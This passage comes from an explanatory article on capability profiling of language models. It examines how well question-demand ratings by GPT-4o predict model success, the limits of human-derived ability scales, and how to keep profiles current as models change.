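These studies used models that are now old, and current models make fewer mistakes on easy questions. Their mistakes are not necessarily easier to predict, because a user who rarely sees a mistake has little to learn from. An ability profile might help the user, but Zhou and colleagues measured how well a program predicts from the ratings, not whether people predict better after reading a profile. An experiment could test this by showing the profile to half of the participants.

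### Whether to trust the ratings

GPT-4o rated the questions, and it was also the model whose results the ratings predicted best on familiar tasks, so it may have rated questions as demanding when they were hard for GPT-4o. If so, the ratings should have worked much less well for models from other companies, but Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.88 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ratings also agreed with those of people, although these people belonged to the team that developed the method.

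The predictions are a further check on the ratings, because random ratings would have predicted nothing. But they support the ratings only as a set, and don't show that each scale measures what it is named for. Some scales rise and fall together, and Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as all 18. A rating labelled "logical reasoning" could partly reflect technical vocabulary. It could still help predict success, but give a misleading explanation of a failure. To test the label, an evaluator could write pairs of questions that differ only in the logic they require, and see whether the rating and the model's success rate both change.

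The ratings are most doubtful for the hardest questions, because GPT-4o may rate a problem's demands incorrectly if it cannot solve the problem. A better model could redo the ratings, but the new ones might not match the old, and then nobody could compare abilities measured before and after the change.

### Human scales for models

The scales come mainly from research on people and animals, and a model may fail for reasons those researchers never had to consider. Zhou and colleagues left out human traits that make little sense for a model, such as processing speed, and added atypicality to allow for memorised material. This should help with cases like the ciphers, where GPT-4 did worse with unusual shifts. But none of the scales covers, for example, how a tokenizer splits words. If that causes a failure, the predictor will treat the failure as noise or as a weakness in another ability, just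 as Burden and colleagues' layout misjudged the agent that could handle only cups.

Zhou and colleagues invite researchers to add a scale when they discover such a cause. In the meantime, human terms have the advantage that teachers and regulators understand them. A scale derived purely from models' results might predict better, but a teacher couldn't tell from "factor 3 is low" which homework to keep away from the model.

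The levels are also human in that they depend on how many people could answer a question. The researchers based them on education statistics and their own judgement, not on tests of large groups of people. AI Evaluation Digest describes a newer preprint that tries to tie the 18 scales to the success rates of the world's population. The preprint uses language models to extrapolate from the limited groups for which there are data, so the comparison with humans would again depend partly on models.

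### A new map for every model

A profile of GPT-4o does not describe its successor, and companies release new models every few months. But making another profile does not take much work, because the question ratings stay the same and the evaluator only has to run the new model and fit the curves. Zhou and colleagues also made a smaller battery by removing most questions with redundant demands, and it gave nearly the same profiles. By comparison, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because people have to review suspicious runs.

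A more lasting problem is the shortage of questions difficult enough for strong models. When a model succeeds at nearly every level, its curve never falls to 50% within the data, so its ability has to be extrapolated. METR has reached this point with its longest tasks. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for questions at level 5 and above, which would extend the scales without changing the existing levels. Someone would still have to write those questions and check the answers.

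A profile can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. A company may change the weights behind a service, or a user may add a search tool that supplies knowledge her model lacks. She can check the profile with a few dozen questions across the range of demands, writing down how many successes it predicts at each level before running them. If the model does much better or worse than predicted on the questions that require knowledge, she should measure that ability again before relying on the old profile.
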